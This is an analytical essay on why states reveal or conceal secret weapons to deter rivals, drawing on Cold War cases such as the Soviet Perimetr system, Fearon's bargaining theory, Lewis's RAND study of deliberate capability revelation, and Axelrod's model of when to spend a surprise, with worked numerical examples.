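# Revealing Weapons to Deter: Cold War Signalling, the Loss of Surprise, and AI

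## Why a secret weapon cannot deter: terms and background

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both built weapons in secret and then had to decide how much to tell each other. A weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists, but revealing it gives up surprise and lets the enemy start work on a defence. Governments now face a similar choice over advanced artificial intelligence, whose capabilities are hard to observe from outside, spread quickly and come mostly from companies.

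Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by convincing it that the action would fail or do it more harm than good. In deterrence by denial, the defender makes the rival expect to fail, for example by laying a minefield across the only good invasion route. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to retaliate. A country that cannot stop an invading army may still deter an invasion if it can destroy the invader's cities. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment, and so on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard example.

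Deterrence depends on what the rival believes. A signal is a statement or act meant to change a rival's beliefs about one's strength or intentions. Private information is something one side knows about its own strength or will that the other does not. John LaMonica, a US Air Force major writing for the Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies (CSDS, 2021), gives an example of both. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges and then hand grenades near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The explosions were a signal, and Washington had told Moscow beforehand what method it would use. The Soviet side's private information was that B-59 carried a torpedo with a 15-kiloton nuclear warhead, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy assumed that submarines of its class carried no such weapon. The captain believed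 he was under attack and said he would prepare the torpedo for launch, but a senior officer talked him out of it. The torpedo had not deterred the American ships because no one in the US Navy knew it was there.

### The Doomsday Machine and Perimetr

Writers on this subject nearly always cite Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has secretly built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks. The Soviet ambassador mentions the machine only after a rogue American general has launched an attack. When Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, points out that keeping the machine secret defeats its purpose, the ambassador replies that his government was going to announce it at the Party Congress on Monday.

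Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out a second joke in the same scene, when an American general dismisses the machine as a Communist trick. So announcing a weapon may not be enough to deter an enemy. He may want proof, and with some weapons he could learn from that proof how to defeat them.

George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, made Strangelove's point about real weapons: "There's no deterrence in a black program" (quoted in Mahnken (2020), *Selective Disclosure*). A black programme is one whose existence the government does not admit. Keyworth's rule is a little too strong. Lewis (1989), in *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a study for the US Air Force, accepted that a truly hidden capability cannot deter, but added that a cautious enemy with a high opinion of American technology might worry about what he had failed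 to find. That worry could deter him, but he would feel it whether or not any particular secret weapon existed.

The Soviet Union later built something close to Kubrick's machine, called Perimetr. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, calls it a "fail-deadly" system, meaning that retaliation would follow even if an attack wiped out the leadership. The journalist David Hoffman, who reconstructed its history in *The Dead Hand*, explained its origins in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). In the late 1970s Soviet leaders came to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could order a response. The United States deliberately encouraged this fear. In 1980 President Carter signed a secret directive, PD-59, that included the Soviet leadership among its targets, and American officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. NATO was also preparing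 to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Kremlin thought these could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

If warned of an attack, the Soviet leader could switch on Perimetr, leaving the decision whether to retaliate to three or four duty officers in a concrete globe buried outside Moscow. The officers could launch a set of command rockets after confirming from a checklist that the system was on, that all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and that seismic and other instruments showed nuclear strikes. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command whose findings The Independent reported, said that these rockets would fly over nuclear bases and submarines, broadcasting the order to attack.

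Soviet engineers also designed a version that would operate without officers, the "Dead Hand" proper, and former insiders disagree about whether it entered service. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, interviewed Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist who said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. Surikov's director and the Communist Party official in charge of military industry approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev, apparently by then chief of the General Staff, turned it down. Another officer, General Danilevich, said that the military had judged automatic triggers too dangerous and unreliable and had stopped work on them. Yet Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several people interviewed for the same study said the automatic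 trigger did enter service, for use only in a crisis. Surikov is perhaps the best witness, since he had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design.

ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* states without qualification that the Soviets kept Perimetr secret because they feared the Americans would try to disable it if they knew about it. ABC's sources for this were Hoffman "and others", but Hoffman told Daily Kos that he had no proof and only suspected a fear of this kind. His suspicion fits other testimony. Surikov told Hines that the leaders who really understood Soviet missiles and communications did not believe these could survive an attack and then respond effectively, and announcing a backup in case the leadership was killed would have come close to admitting that weakness.

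Valery Yarynich, a communications expert who worked on Perimetr in 1984, thought Moscow should have made it public, and Hoffman calls the secrecy a dangerous mistake. They are surely right about deterrence. An American planner considering a decapitation strike, the attack Perimetr was meant to prevent, would not have taken the system into account. But Perimetr also had a second purpose, which ABC News describes as giving leaders time to think. A leader who can delegate the decision does not have to launch immediately on a doubtful warning, whether or not the Americans know about the system. And no one has shown that an American president came closer to attacking because he didn't know about Perimetr, since Washington already had thousands of Soviet warheads to worry about.

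### Classified, covert and clandestine

Whether the secrecy was a blunder also depends on what kind of secret Perimetr was. In a classified programme, the government restricts access to the details, but the public may know that the programme exists. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, gives the examples of the F-117 and the B-2, American stealth aircraft that the government had acknowledged while strictly limiting access to their technical and operational details. With a covert capability, the owner hides its very existence. Keyworth's black programmes are of this kind, and US Air Force regulations can treat the fact that such a programme exists as a "core secret".

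A clandestine capability, as Green and Long use the term, loses much of its military value once the enemy learns how it works and can counter it. They contrast a new tank, which still works after the enemy has studied photographs of it, with alleged American efforts to stop North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korean engineers find out which flaws those techniques exploit, they can fix those flaws, and little or nothing of the capability may remain.

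Writers define "clandestine" differently. Lewis uses it for an undertaking whose existence may be well known although some details are protected, which is closer to what others call classified. Green and Long's definition is more useful for analysing deterrence because it identifies weapons that lose effectiveness when revealed. By their definition, the Doomsday Machine was covert but not clandestine. It would have worked just as well after being announced, so keeping it secret had no benefit. Perimetr was also covert, but an enemy who knew about it could target its bunker and handful of command rockets. If Hoffman's guess is right, Soviet planners considered Perimetr at least partly clandestine, which makes their silence look less foolish than the ambassador's silence about the Doomsday Machine.

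A state can compromise by admitting that a weapon exists and hiding the details. In his CSDS paper, LaMonica tried to test this on seven historical cases, scoring each for secrecy and for how well the weapon deterred. Only two scored high for deterrence, North Korea's nuclear weapons and Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile, and in both the owner had advertised the weapon while concealing numbers and locations. This is at most suggestive, because the scores are LaMonica's own judgements and other things besides secrecy policy may explain why nobody has attacked North Korea. He also scores Soviet secrecy about the missiles in Cuba inconsistently, as "moderate" in the text and "high" in the table. If "moderate" is correct, partial secrecy failed in one case out of three.

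### The Cold War setting

The American and Soviet governments began with opposite habits of secrecy. In Washington, Congress had to approve spending, and traces of secret weapons appeared in the budget. Lewis describes entries with blacked-out sums, entries with mysterious code names, and large catch-all lines for "classified" or "special" programmes. These programmes had once been mainly intelligence systems. Their number apparently grew a good deal during the 1980s, and by 1989 they included front-line combat aircraft, because the United States was relying on secret technology to offset the Soviet Union's larger numbers. Two drones designed to circle over a battlefield and attack radars, Tacit Rainbow and Seek Spinner, were at first completely hidden in the budget, but political infighting over defence money allegedly helped reveal their purpose.

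The Soviet government had no open budget debate and could choose what to display. Mahnken notes that it routinely used parades to show new hardware. It could also hide very large programmes. Hoffman told Daily Kos that the Soviet biological weapons programme, concealed inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, involved 50,000 people.

Neither side could count on keeping everything hidden, because each spent heavily on watching the other. When Reagan spoke in January 1985 of building a shield against nuclear missiles, the KGB ordered its agents around the world to find out more, and according to Hoffman much of what they sent back came from newspapers. US intelligence also observed a test of Perimetr. The Independent reports that on 13 November 1984 it monitored two long-range Soviet missile launches forty minutes apart, first a communications rocket and then an SS-18,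 a heavy nuclear missile, which the Soviets fired by remote control. Yet Hoffman maintains that Washington did not know about the system until after the Soviet Union collapsed, which would mean that US intelligence recorded the test without learning what the system was for.

Soviet analysts had a similar difficulty with American missiles. They could see from satellite photographs that the silos were rather close together and had relatively little protection overhead. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the high command concluded that such vulnerable weapons must be meant for a first strike. Intelligence services were often good at finding objects and much worse at working out what their owners meant to do with them, which is one reason a government might explain a weapon itself. Lewis calls this deliberate capability revelation, or deliberate revelation for short, meaning the intentional release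 of true information about a hidden military capability to influence a rival. The Air Force had asked for work on the idea in 1982.

### What showing and hiding cost

Revealing a weapon has two disadvantages. The first is the immediate loss of surprise, which may leave an enemy who meets an unknown weapon in battle briefly unable to react. The second is that the rival can, over time, develop countermeasures, which are changes in equipment, tactics or procedure that reduce what the weapon can do. Lewis thought the main good reason for hiding a programme from Moscow was to prevent early countermeasures. He also pointed out that a revealed capability need not become useless overnight. It has a remaining "shelf life", which depends on the weapon and on the rival's time and will to respond. Countermeasures take away a modest part of an ordinary tank's value, but they can take away nearly all the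 value of a clandestine capability.

When a state hides a weapon, its rival underestimates its strength. Soviet staffs compared Soviet and American forces and advised their leaders on how a war might go. Any American weapon they did not know about was missing from the comparison, so the better the United States kept its secrets, the stronger the Soviet Union would look to its own planners. In Lewis's worst case, this error would help persuade Moscow to start a war it would lose.

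The testimony that Burr and Savranskaya published only partly supports this fear. Soviet leaders were far from overconfident about nuclear war. A 1968 Defence Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win one even if it struck first, and nearly everyone interviewed believed that the United States was preparing its own first strike. The interviewees were speaking at the very end of the Cold War or just after it, and may have wanted to appear cautious, but their accounts agree on this point. The General Staff did, however, think that it had the conventional advantage in Central Europe and could win there without nuclear weapons. If American secrecy misled Moscow anywhere, it was probably in that estimate, since the hidden American aircraft were supposed to offset the Soviet advantage in numbers.

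## How showing a weapon changes a rival's decision

American secrecy may have left Soviet planners too confident about a conventional war in Europe. But an overconfident state can make demands before going to war, and its rival can meet some of them. Many political scientists start from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why misjudged strength sometimes leads to fighting instead of a settlement.

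### War as failed bargaining

Both sides lose something in a war, so Fearon asks why they cannot agree beforehand on roughly the terms it would produce. In his example, two states want to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each state, which is half of $100, minus the $20 spent. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, and Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range.

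The range of acceptable splits disappears if the two sides are too optimistic. If each feels certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both of them $80. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate of their chances. Among such leaders, a disagreement this large must come from private information, such as a weapon that only one side knows about. (He doesn't deny that leaders also fool themselves, but he wants to know whether war could happen even if they didn't.) This leaves the puzzle of why the two sides don't avoid the cost of war by telling each other what they know.

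Rival states hold back information about their strength because each wants good terms. A weak state gains by claiming to be strong, so its rival has reason to ignore all such claims, including true ones. Fearon uses a simple model to show that an announcement that costs nothing does not change what a rival demands. If an announcement did make the rival demand less, every state would make it, weak or strong, and the rival would learn nothing from it. An informative signal has to cost something that a weaker or less determined state would not pay. Building weapons and mobilising troops can both be signals of this kind. A strong state may also have a reason to keep quiet, since revealing its strength could expose it to countermoves or remove the advantage of striking first.

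Fearon's main example of hidden strength is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost sure that Russia would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its army, and it had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japanese forces. Nearly all historians who have studied the case closely think that Japan would have accepted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government saw no need to offer a real one because it thought Japan was too weak to attack.

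Japan could not correct this mistake by announcing that its army was good, because Russia had no reason to believe the claim. If Japan had explained how it meant to win, it might have spoiled the plan.

Sometimes, though, a side can prove its strength without giving up an advantage. David Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (2015) describes how about 24,000 Confederate troops surrounded a much smaller Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, during the American Civil War. The Union commander, John Wilder, refused to surrender to a force he had not seen. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without a battle. The Confederates lost nothing by this because Wilder could do nothing about what he saw. Revealing strength was riskier for Japan in 1904, as it is for the owner of any weapon that an enemy can learn to counter.

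### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much a state can lose to countermeasures before revealing a weapon becomes a mistake. Suppose a challenger and a defender dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 8 in a war, whoever won. The challenger believes he would win with probability 0.6, but the defender has a hidden weapon that reduces the probability to 0.4.

The challenger values war at 60 less 8, so he won't settle for less than 52. The defender knows about the weapon and expects to win with probability 0.6, so the defender also values war at 52 and will give up no more than 48. They fight because no settlement is acceptable to both.

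If the defender shows the weapon and the challenger believes it, both put the challenger's chance of winning at 0.4. The challenger will now accept anything above 32, and the defender will still give up as much as 48. Suppose they divide the prize according to their true strength, with 40 going to the challenger and 60 to the defender. When costs are equal, the standard Nash bargaining solution gives the same result, because each side gets what war is worth to it plus half of the 16 points they save by not fighting. Showing the weapon has gained the defender 8 points.

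But the challenger can now start work on countermeasures, which may restore some of the 20 points the weapon took off his chances.

| Situation | Challenger's chance of winning, as he sees it | Least he will accept | Most the defender will give up | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon hidden | 0.60 | 52 | 48 | 52, by fighting |
| Weapon shown, no countermeasures | 0.40 | 32 | 48 | 60 |
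| Weapon shown, challenger wins back 5 points | 0.45 | 37 | 53 | 55 |
| Weapon shown, challenger wins back 8 points | 0.48 | 40 | 56 | 52 |
| Weapon shown, challenger wins back all 20 points | 0.60 | 52 | 68 | 40 |

So the defender should show the weapon only if countermeasures would win back fewer than 8 of the 20 points. If they would win back more, the defender does better to keep the secret and fight, even though both sides know that war is wasteful. How many points the challenger recovers depends partly on how quickly and willingly he counters the weapon, which Green and Long's later article *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) treats as responsiveness. Uniqueness, or how hard the weapon would be for its owner to replace, affects how much the loss matters.

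The figure of 8 depends on how the two sides bargain. In Fearon's model, the challenger makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. He would push the defender down to 52, the same as the defender expected from fighting, so the defender would gain nothing by showing the weapon. If the defender could make the final offer, the challenger would have to accept 32, and the defender could lose up to 16 points to countermeasures before regretting the disclosure. Even then, it would be a mistake to show a weapon that the challenger could counter completely.

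Whether the secret leads to war also depends on how much war would cost. The challenger overestimates his chances by 20 points, and this leads to war only because the two sides' combined costs are just 16. If war cost each of them 50, the challenger would accept as little as 10 and the defender would give up as much as 90, so they would have plenty of room to settle despite the secret. Nuclear war is an extreme case of high costs. A hidden weapon that slightly shifts the odds of victory should be less likely to cause war between two nuclear powers than between rivals who both expect to survive a conventional war, although the defender may still get worse terms by hiding it.

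The challenger also still gets something, accepting 40 instead of the 52 or more he had hoped for. If the defender offered him nothing, it would have to reduce his chance of winning below 8 in 100 or make the war much more expensive to deter him from fighting. A state that refuses to compromise therefore needs a far more impressive weapon than one that only wants better terms.

Finally, the table assumes that countermeasures take effect before the settlement, though in practice they may take years. A defender who shows the weapon in a crisis can collect 60 at once, but the challenger can make new demands once he has caught up. Fearon argues that a state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight now, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to ask for more later. A state that has revealed a weapon is in roughly this position if its rival is learning to beat it.

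### Why a strong state may pretend to be weak

Fearon wrote that nobody had yet developed a theory of why states conceal their strength. Lindsey later did so with a model in which a state can truthfully reveal its capabilities at no cost, as the Confederates did at Munfordville. In most earlier models, this would have prevented war, because strong states would prove their strength and everyone would treat the rest as weak. In Lindsey's model, each side also chooses a military strategy, and chooses better if it knows what its opponent can do. Information therefore changes who is likely to win as well as what terms each side will accept. A state conceals its capabilities and fights when surprise is worth more on the battlefield than the concession it could get by revealing them.

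The same reasoning applies to weak states. Before invading Sicily in 1943, the Allies led German commanders to believe that an army in the eastern Mediterranean was ready to attack Greece. No such army existed, but the Germans overestimated their enemy, and the deception drew some of their forces away from Sicily. Lindsey concludes that overestimating an enemy can lead to war, as underestimating him can, because the enemy can gain more from fighting a badly prepared opponent than from the extra concessions that opponent would make out of fear. Lewis worried only about Soviet planners underestimating the United States, and on Lindsey's account correcting that mistake would not remove every reason to fight.

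China's entry into the Korean War shows how hard the choice can be. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, and China wanted to stop them from uniting the country by force. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, recounts how the Chinese army secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea, marching over mountain roads and hiding men, animals and equipment by day. When General MacArthur launched what he expected to be the final offensive on 24 November, the American command thought its force of over 440,000 faced at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". A mass Chinese counterattack shattered the offensive. The economist Thomas Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, since entering openly and early might have persuaded the UN command to stop where it was.

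Slantchev argues that China needed to look strong to deter the Americans, but weak in case deterrence failed. If China had shown its divisions, American aircraft might have destroyed them on the march, and Washington might have sent more forces. In his model, a state makes a demand and its rival either accepts it or fights. Before fighting, the rival can pay for extra forces, which is worth the money only against a strong opponent. A strong state that makes a large demand reveals its strength and faces a better-prepared enemy if the rival refuses. So it sometimes makes the modest demand a weak state would make. It then gets worse terms if the rival accepts, but has the advantage of surprise if the rival fights.

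This could explain China's decision, but it doesn't prove that Beijing reasoned this way. Some historians think China had already decided to fight, in which case its secrecy needs no special explanation. Either way, the Americans kept advancing because they did not know what they were facing.

### Lewis on revelation in a crisis

These models leave out the people who have to notice a weapon, understand it and tell their leaders. Lewis was more interested in these people. In 1982, Major General Perry Smith, the Air Force's director of plans, had asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force, to look particularly at revealing weapons in a crisis.

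Lewis considered two ways to use a revelation. The first is to reveal a weapon in a crisis to upset the calculations of an enemy who is about to attack, so that he calls off the attack or at least makes it less harmful. The second is to release information in peacetime, so that the enemy's planners trust their routine estimates of American strength a little less. Lewis thought the benefits of the crisis use would seldom, if ever, outweigh the drawbacks.

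He argues that a weapon would have to meet four requirements to stop a crisis. One is that the enemy must not have expected it. Few large weapons could meet this requirement, because they need crews, training and supplies. Even if the Soviet Union had built an aircraft carrier in complete secrecy, its pilots would have needed years of practice flying from it, which would have revealed the ship.

The weapon must also matter enough to shake the enemy's leaders. Most new weapons do an old job better, so the enemy can fall back on other defences. If Soviet forces could not shoot down a new stealth aircraft, they could attack its airfields or disperse its targets.

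The owner must also be confident that the enemy has not already discovered the secret and adjusted to it. The effect on the enemy must be predictable, so that the demonstration does not embarrass the owner. Lewis recalls that four test launches of American Minuteman missiles from operational silos went badly in the 1960s. The Air Force reported that it had fixed the problems but held no more such tests, largely because planners worried about what further failures would signal.

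The atomic bomb of 1945 came close to meeting all four requirements, and American officials did discuss demonstrating it to Japan before using it on a city. Lewis suspected that it was the only weapon in modern history that could meet them. His view seems a little too strict, and he allows that a weapon need not be decisive to have an effect, since people in a crisis may overestimate the importance of a dramatic event. But he has good reasons to expect most weapons to fall short.

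To deter a rival, a revealed weapon has to impress the leaders who decide on war. A new American device for finding submarines would alarm a Soviet submarine commander, but it might mean little to an air force general or a political adviser. The more technical the disclosure, the more those leaders depend on specialists to explain it. Specialists also want funding, which may make leaders doubt their warnings. If the Soviet air force said it needed an expensive answer to a new American aircraft, its superiors might remember how often it had made such claims before and take the warning much less seriously.

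Leaders may also hide their reaction. Stalin pretended not to care about the American atomic bomb, at least until he had one of his own, so an American planner watching his reaction might have concluded that the bomb had not impressed him.

Lewis worries most that revealing a weapon might be so convincing that it provokes an attack. An enemy who sees that a new weapon will soon put his goal out of reach may attack at once, either to destroy the weapon or to take what he wants while he can. Lewis imagines an American breakthrough that makes the oceans "transparent", which the Navy announces by dropping a sonar buoy directly over every Soviet submarine on patrol. The Soviet government would certainly understand that its second-strike force was no longer safe, and it might attack rather than wait to see what the United States did next.

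He is similarly cautious about revealing a reliable ability to kill most of the Soviet leadership, which he thinks might never be wise, however serious the crisis. Lewis correctly guessed that Moscow had probably prepared for this threat by arranging for others to take over command, since the Soviet Union had by then built Perimetr.

German chemists made the first effective nerve agents in the late 1930s. By Lewis's account, Germany concealed them partly because other countries might have taken an announcement as a threat and used their own chemical weapons first.

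### Britain with an atomic bomb in 1938

Lewis tests his doubts with an imaginary case in which revealing a weapon has every technical advantage. The United States has secretly built the atomic bomb by the late 1930s and lends a few bombs to Britain before the 1938 Munich conference, where in reality Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In Lewis's version, they refuse and hint at secret weapons. Hitler doubts that they mean it and invades Czechoslovakia and then Poland. A British committee now has to decide how to convince him.

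The committee could tell German scientists about advances in nuclear physics. But the Germans probably know enough already not to be impressed, and theory would not prove that Britain had a working bomb. The committee could instead show them the solution to a design problem that has held up their own atomic project, but this might give them the missing piece they need.

Britain could instead explode a bomb somewhere remote. The bomb might fail, which would be disastrous for British credibility. If it worked, Hitler might still doubt that Britain could deliver one in war, and he might take the choice of an empty target as a sign that the British were afraid to fight.

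The remaining option is to attack a real German target. This would prove that Britain had the bomb and was willing to use it, but if Hitler did not give in, it would also start the war that the committee set out to prevent. The Luftwaffe might persuade him that it could shoot down enough British bombers, and Britain would have few bombs left. An unprovoked attack might also appall neutral Americans. Even if Germany backed down, Lewis expects that it would build its own bomb and prepare its defences, making a later war far more destructive.

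The story is a good account of how hard it is to prove possession of a secret weapon without giving it away or using it. It is weaker evidence about crises in general, and Lewis concedes that it settles nothing by itself. He chose an opponent whose aims he considers irreconcilable with Britain's, and Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception to his own assumption that leaders dislike gambling on war. A more cautious government might have stopped after the remote explosion. Lewis also treats a postponed war as little better than a failure, though many governments on the edge of war would welcome a few years' delay.

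He argues more generally that states get into crises for political reasons, and that the military balance measures their rivalry but doesn't cause it. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 even though the Americans had far greater resources. If leaders believe they have to act, or that the enemy lacks the will to fight, a better estimate of its weapons may not stop them.

Lewis thinks a sudden revelation should work best in limited disputes, where the rival government can retreat without humiliation and has time to study what it has seen. In a great crisis, the rival may no longer be open to persuasion. But the owner has the least reason to give up a valuable secret in a limited dispute, because the secret may be worth more than what is at stake. Lewis asks whether Britain, if it had possessed stealthy Harrier jets in 1982, should have used them against the airfield at Port Stanley in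 the Falklands and risked showing the world how they worked.

### Why peacetime looked more promising

In peacetime, a revelation can work without changing anyone's mind about an attack. Lewis hoped only that it would make Soviet planners less sure of their estimates, and so make their leaders slower to choose war in a later crisis. Cautious planners already worried about undiscovered American weapons, and a few surprises would strengthen that worry.

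Lewis gives no numbers, but the worked example can show why this might help. Suppose the defender keeps the important weapon hidden but has surprised the challenger before, perhaps by showing him an older one. The challenger now thinks there is an even chance that he has overlooked a weapon as damaging as the real one. His estimate of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and he will settle for 42. The defender will give up as much as 48, so a deal is possible while the weapon stays secret. A peaceful settlement becomes possible once the challenger thinks the chance that he has overlooked such a weapon is slightly more than one in five.

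The defender gets between 52 and 58 this way, less than the 60 he could get by showing everything, but he gives the challenger nothing specific to counter. Lewis noticed this advantage. If Soviet planners doubted that the United States would sacrifice its best technology just to make an impression, a nearly obsolete weapon might frighten them more than a new one, because they would wonder what had replaced the old one.

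A well-timed disclosure might also push the Soviet Union into a poor investment. Lewis imagines Soviet designers choosing between a fast, noisy submarine and a slower, quieter one. If the US Navy would rather face the fast one, it could make quietness look like a waste of money by revealing a system that suggests it can already detect very quiet submarines.

He has historical examples of rivals reacting in this way, though none fits perfectly. The Soviet Union developed the SA-5 missile and the MiG-25 fighter at great expense in response to the B-70, an American bomber designed to fly very high and fast. The United States then chose to attack at low altitude with other aircraft, which neither weapon was especially suited to counter. The example is imperfect because the B-70 had never been secret.

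In the 1930s, American submarine officers became so afraid of aircraft and sonar that they trained to attack from as far away as possible. They sank few ships early in the war against Japan and did much better once they attacked from closer range. Japan benefited from their fear without having tried to create it.

Lewis's strongest case may be the Soviet missile test of 1957, which proved that the Soviet Union could build a rocket able to reach the United States. By his account, the Soviet Union had no substantially new intercontinental force until about 1964, yet the test affected the size and timing of many American nuclear programmes. This shows that a technical display can change a rival's decisions. The test may not have helped the Soviet Union, however, since the Americans responded by building up their own forces faster. A government that frightens a rival's planners with an uncertain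 threat should expect that they may become more cautious about war and still buy more weapons.

Lewis distinguishes "stark" disclosures, which are single revelations for a particular purpose, from "plotted" disclosure, a continuing programme of small ones. He thought the continuing programme unworkable, although it sounds better suited to keeping Soviet planners uncertain. It would need a detailed and current record of what the Soviet Union knew about each American secret, and errors in that record could mislead the Americans. The armed services would have to share details of programmes they kept secret even from each other. If Soviet analysts came to think that Washington was always trying to manipulate them, they might also dismiss true disclosures and underestimate the weapons they only suspected.

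He therefore recommended occasional disclosures when a good opportunity arose, for example when a secret had already begun to leak. Each secret programme could keep a short plan that named the audience a disclosure should reach and estimated how fast the weapon would lose its value afterwards. He still expected modest results. The main advantage of disclosing in peacetime is that a disappointing result does less harm, because nobody is relying on the disclosure to stop a war.

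### The case for revealing in a crisis

A more recent study is more optimistic about crises. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, presents a formal model of a crisis between an aggressor and a defender. Each has private information about its strength, as in Fearon's account, and must decide whether to reveal a hidden weapon. The study finds three situations in which revealing it is rational.

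They call the first "reveal to substitute". One state is much stronger than its rival realises, and it shows a new weapon instead of making a more direct threat. For example, if China sent ships and aircraft to cut off Taiwan, the United States might reveal a new capability before it moved more forces towards the island. This is closest to the worked example, because the rival has misjudged the balance and the revelation corrects that mistake.

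In "reveal to reduce risk", the two sides are about equally strong, but the aggressor is taking excessive risks. Jensen and colleagues draw on prospect theory, a psychological theory that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Leaders who believe they are losing ground at home or abroad may push a crisis further than the odds justify. The defender reveals a hidden weapon to make these leaders reconsider the odds, which gains time for talks.

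"Reveal to compensate" applies to a state that has done badly in another war. Russian forces struggled in Ukraine, which lowered NATO governments' opinion of Russian strength, so Russia has a reason to show new weapons that might raise that opinion again. Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to do more of this than the United States in the years after 2024.

Much of the optimism comes from the model's assumption that the rival notices the new weapon, interprets it correctly and recalculates his chances. Lewis's doubts were mostly about whether this would happen. Jensen and colleagues recognise that it is difficult. They say the revealing state needs detailed intelligence about the rival's leaders and must support the disclosure with diplomacy, and they propose reorganising American planning to make this possible. Lewis also thought the United States needed to understand Soviet decision-making,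 but he doubted that it could ever understand it well enough.

A leader who is gambling to avoid a loss has, by assumption, stopped weighing the odds in the ordinary way, so worse odds may not calm him. He may decide he has to act before the new weapon is deployed in large numbers. A state that has just performed badly in a war has an unusually strong motive to exaggerate, and Fearon's argument about claims that are easy to make suggests that its rivals should discount what it shows them unless the proof is very good.

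Jensen and colleagues describe the American and Chinese positions on Taiwan as indivisible, meaning that no compromise would satisfy both. If so, the defender has no share to offer, and revealing a weapon would have to deter a challenger that would get nothing by backing down. That is much harder than in the worked example, where the challenger gets 40.

A model of this kind can show which conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not that governments behave that way. Jensen and colleagues use real and imaginary crises to illustrate their three cases, not to test them.

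In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser used new data from actual crises to study threats that demand a change in a rival's behaviour. They found that such threats work better when the threatening state also mobilises its forces. This is probably because mobilisation improves the state's local military position, not because it makes backing down politically embarrassing. This counts somewhat against Lewis's view that the military balance has little influence once a crisis has begun.

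But a state that mobilises puts real troops and weapons within reach of the dispute, while a state that reveals a secret weapon may have only a prototype, or a handful of aircraft on the other side of the world. The finding is most encouraging for hidden weapons already in place in large numbers, which Lewis thought were the hardest to hide.

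## What surprise is worth and when to spend it

A state that mobilises its army gives away little, because it could hardly have hidden the army anyway. A state with a secret weapon has more to lose by revealing it, because it may want the surprise for a later war. It has to estimate how much the surprise would help then and how likely the secret is to last that long.

### Axelrod's rule

*The rational timing of surprise* (1979), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, examines when to use a means of surprise, such as a broken code, a spy, a double agent or a new weapon. Using one usually risks exposing it, so a government must decide whether today's occasion is important enough or whether to wait for a bigger one. The US Air Force made such a choice in 1986, when it kept the F-117 out of the raid on Libya.

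*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapts the model to cyberattacks. These often rely on "zero-day" exploits, which use software flaws that the victim does not yet know about and can repair after discovering them.

Each year in the model, the owner of a secret sees what is at stake and decides whether to use the secret. He knows how often large and small stakes come up, but not when the next large one will come. "Persistence", P, is the chance that the secret will still work next year if he doesn't use it now, and "stealth", S, is the same chance if he does. A discount factor, w, reflects that people value a gain next year less than the same gain today. Axelrod and Iliev suggest about 0.9.

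Let V be the value of holding the secret. If the owner uses it today, he gets today's stakes, s, plus whatever he can still expect from it later, which is wSV. If he waits, he can expect wPV. He should therefore use it when

s ≥ wV(P − S)

The right-hand side is the threshold, T. V in turn depends on the threshold he chooses. If p is the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold, and G is the average stake in the years when they do, then

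V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

For example, suppose a die roll sets each year's stakes, and using the secret always gives it away, so S is 0. If w and P are both 0.9, then wP is 0.81. If the secret leaks faster, so that P is about 0.56, wP is 0.5. The table shows what the secret is worth under each policy the owner might adopt.

| Use the secret on a roll of | Value if wP = 0.81 | Value if wP = 0.5 |
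|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 or more | 3.85 | 3.64 |
| 3 or more | 4.11 | 3.60 |
| 4 or more | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 5 or more | 3.99 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 3.08 | 1.71 |

The owner of the durable secret should wait for a 4 or higher. Holding it is worth 4.2, so the threshold is 0.81 times 4.2, or 3.4, and a roll of 3 falls just short. The owner of the leaky secret should use it on any roll except a 1. Both owners would do worse by saving the secret for a 6 than by using it immediately, because it may leak before a 6 comes up.

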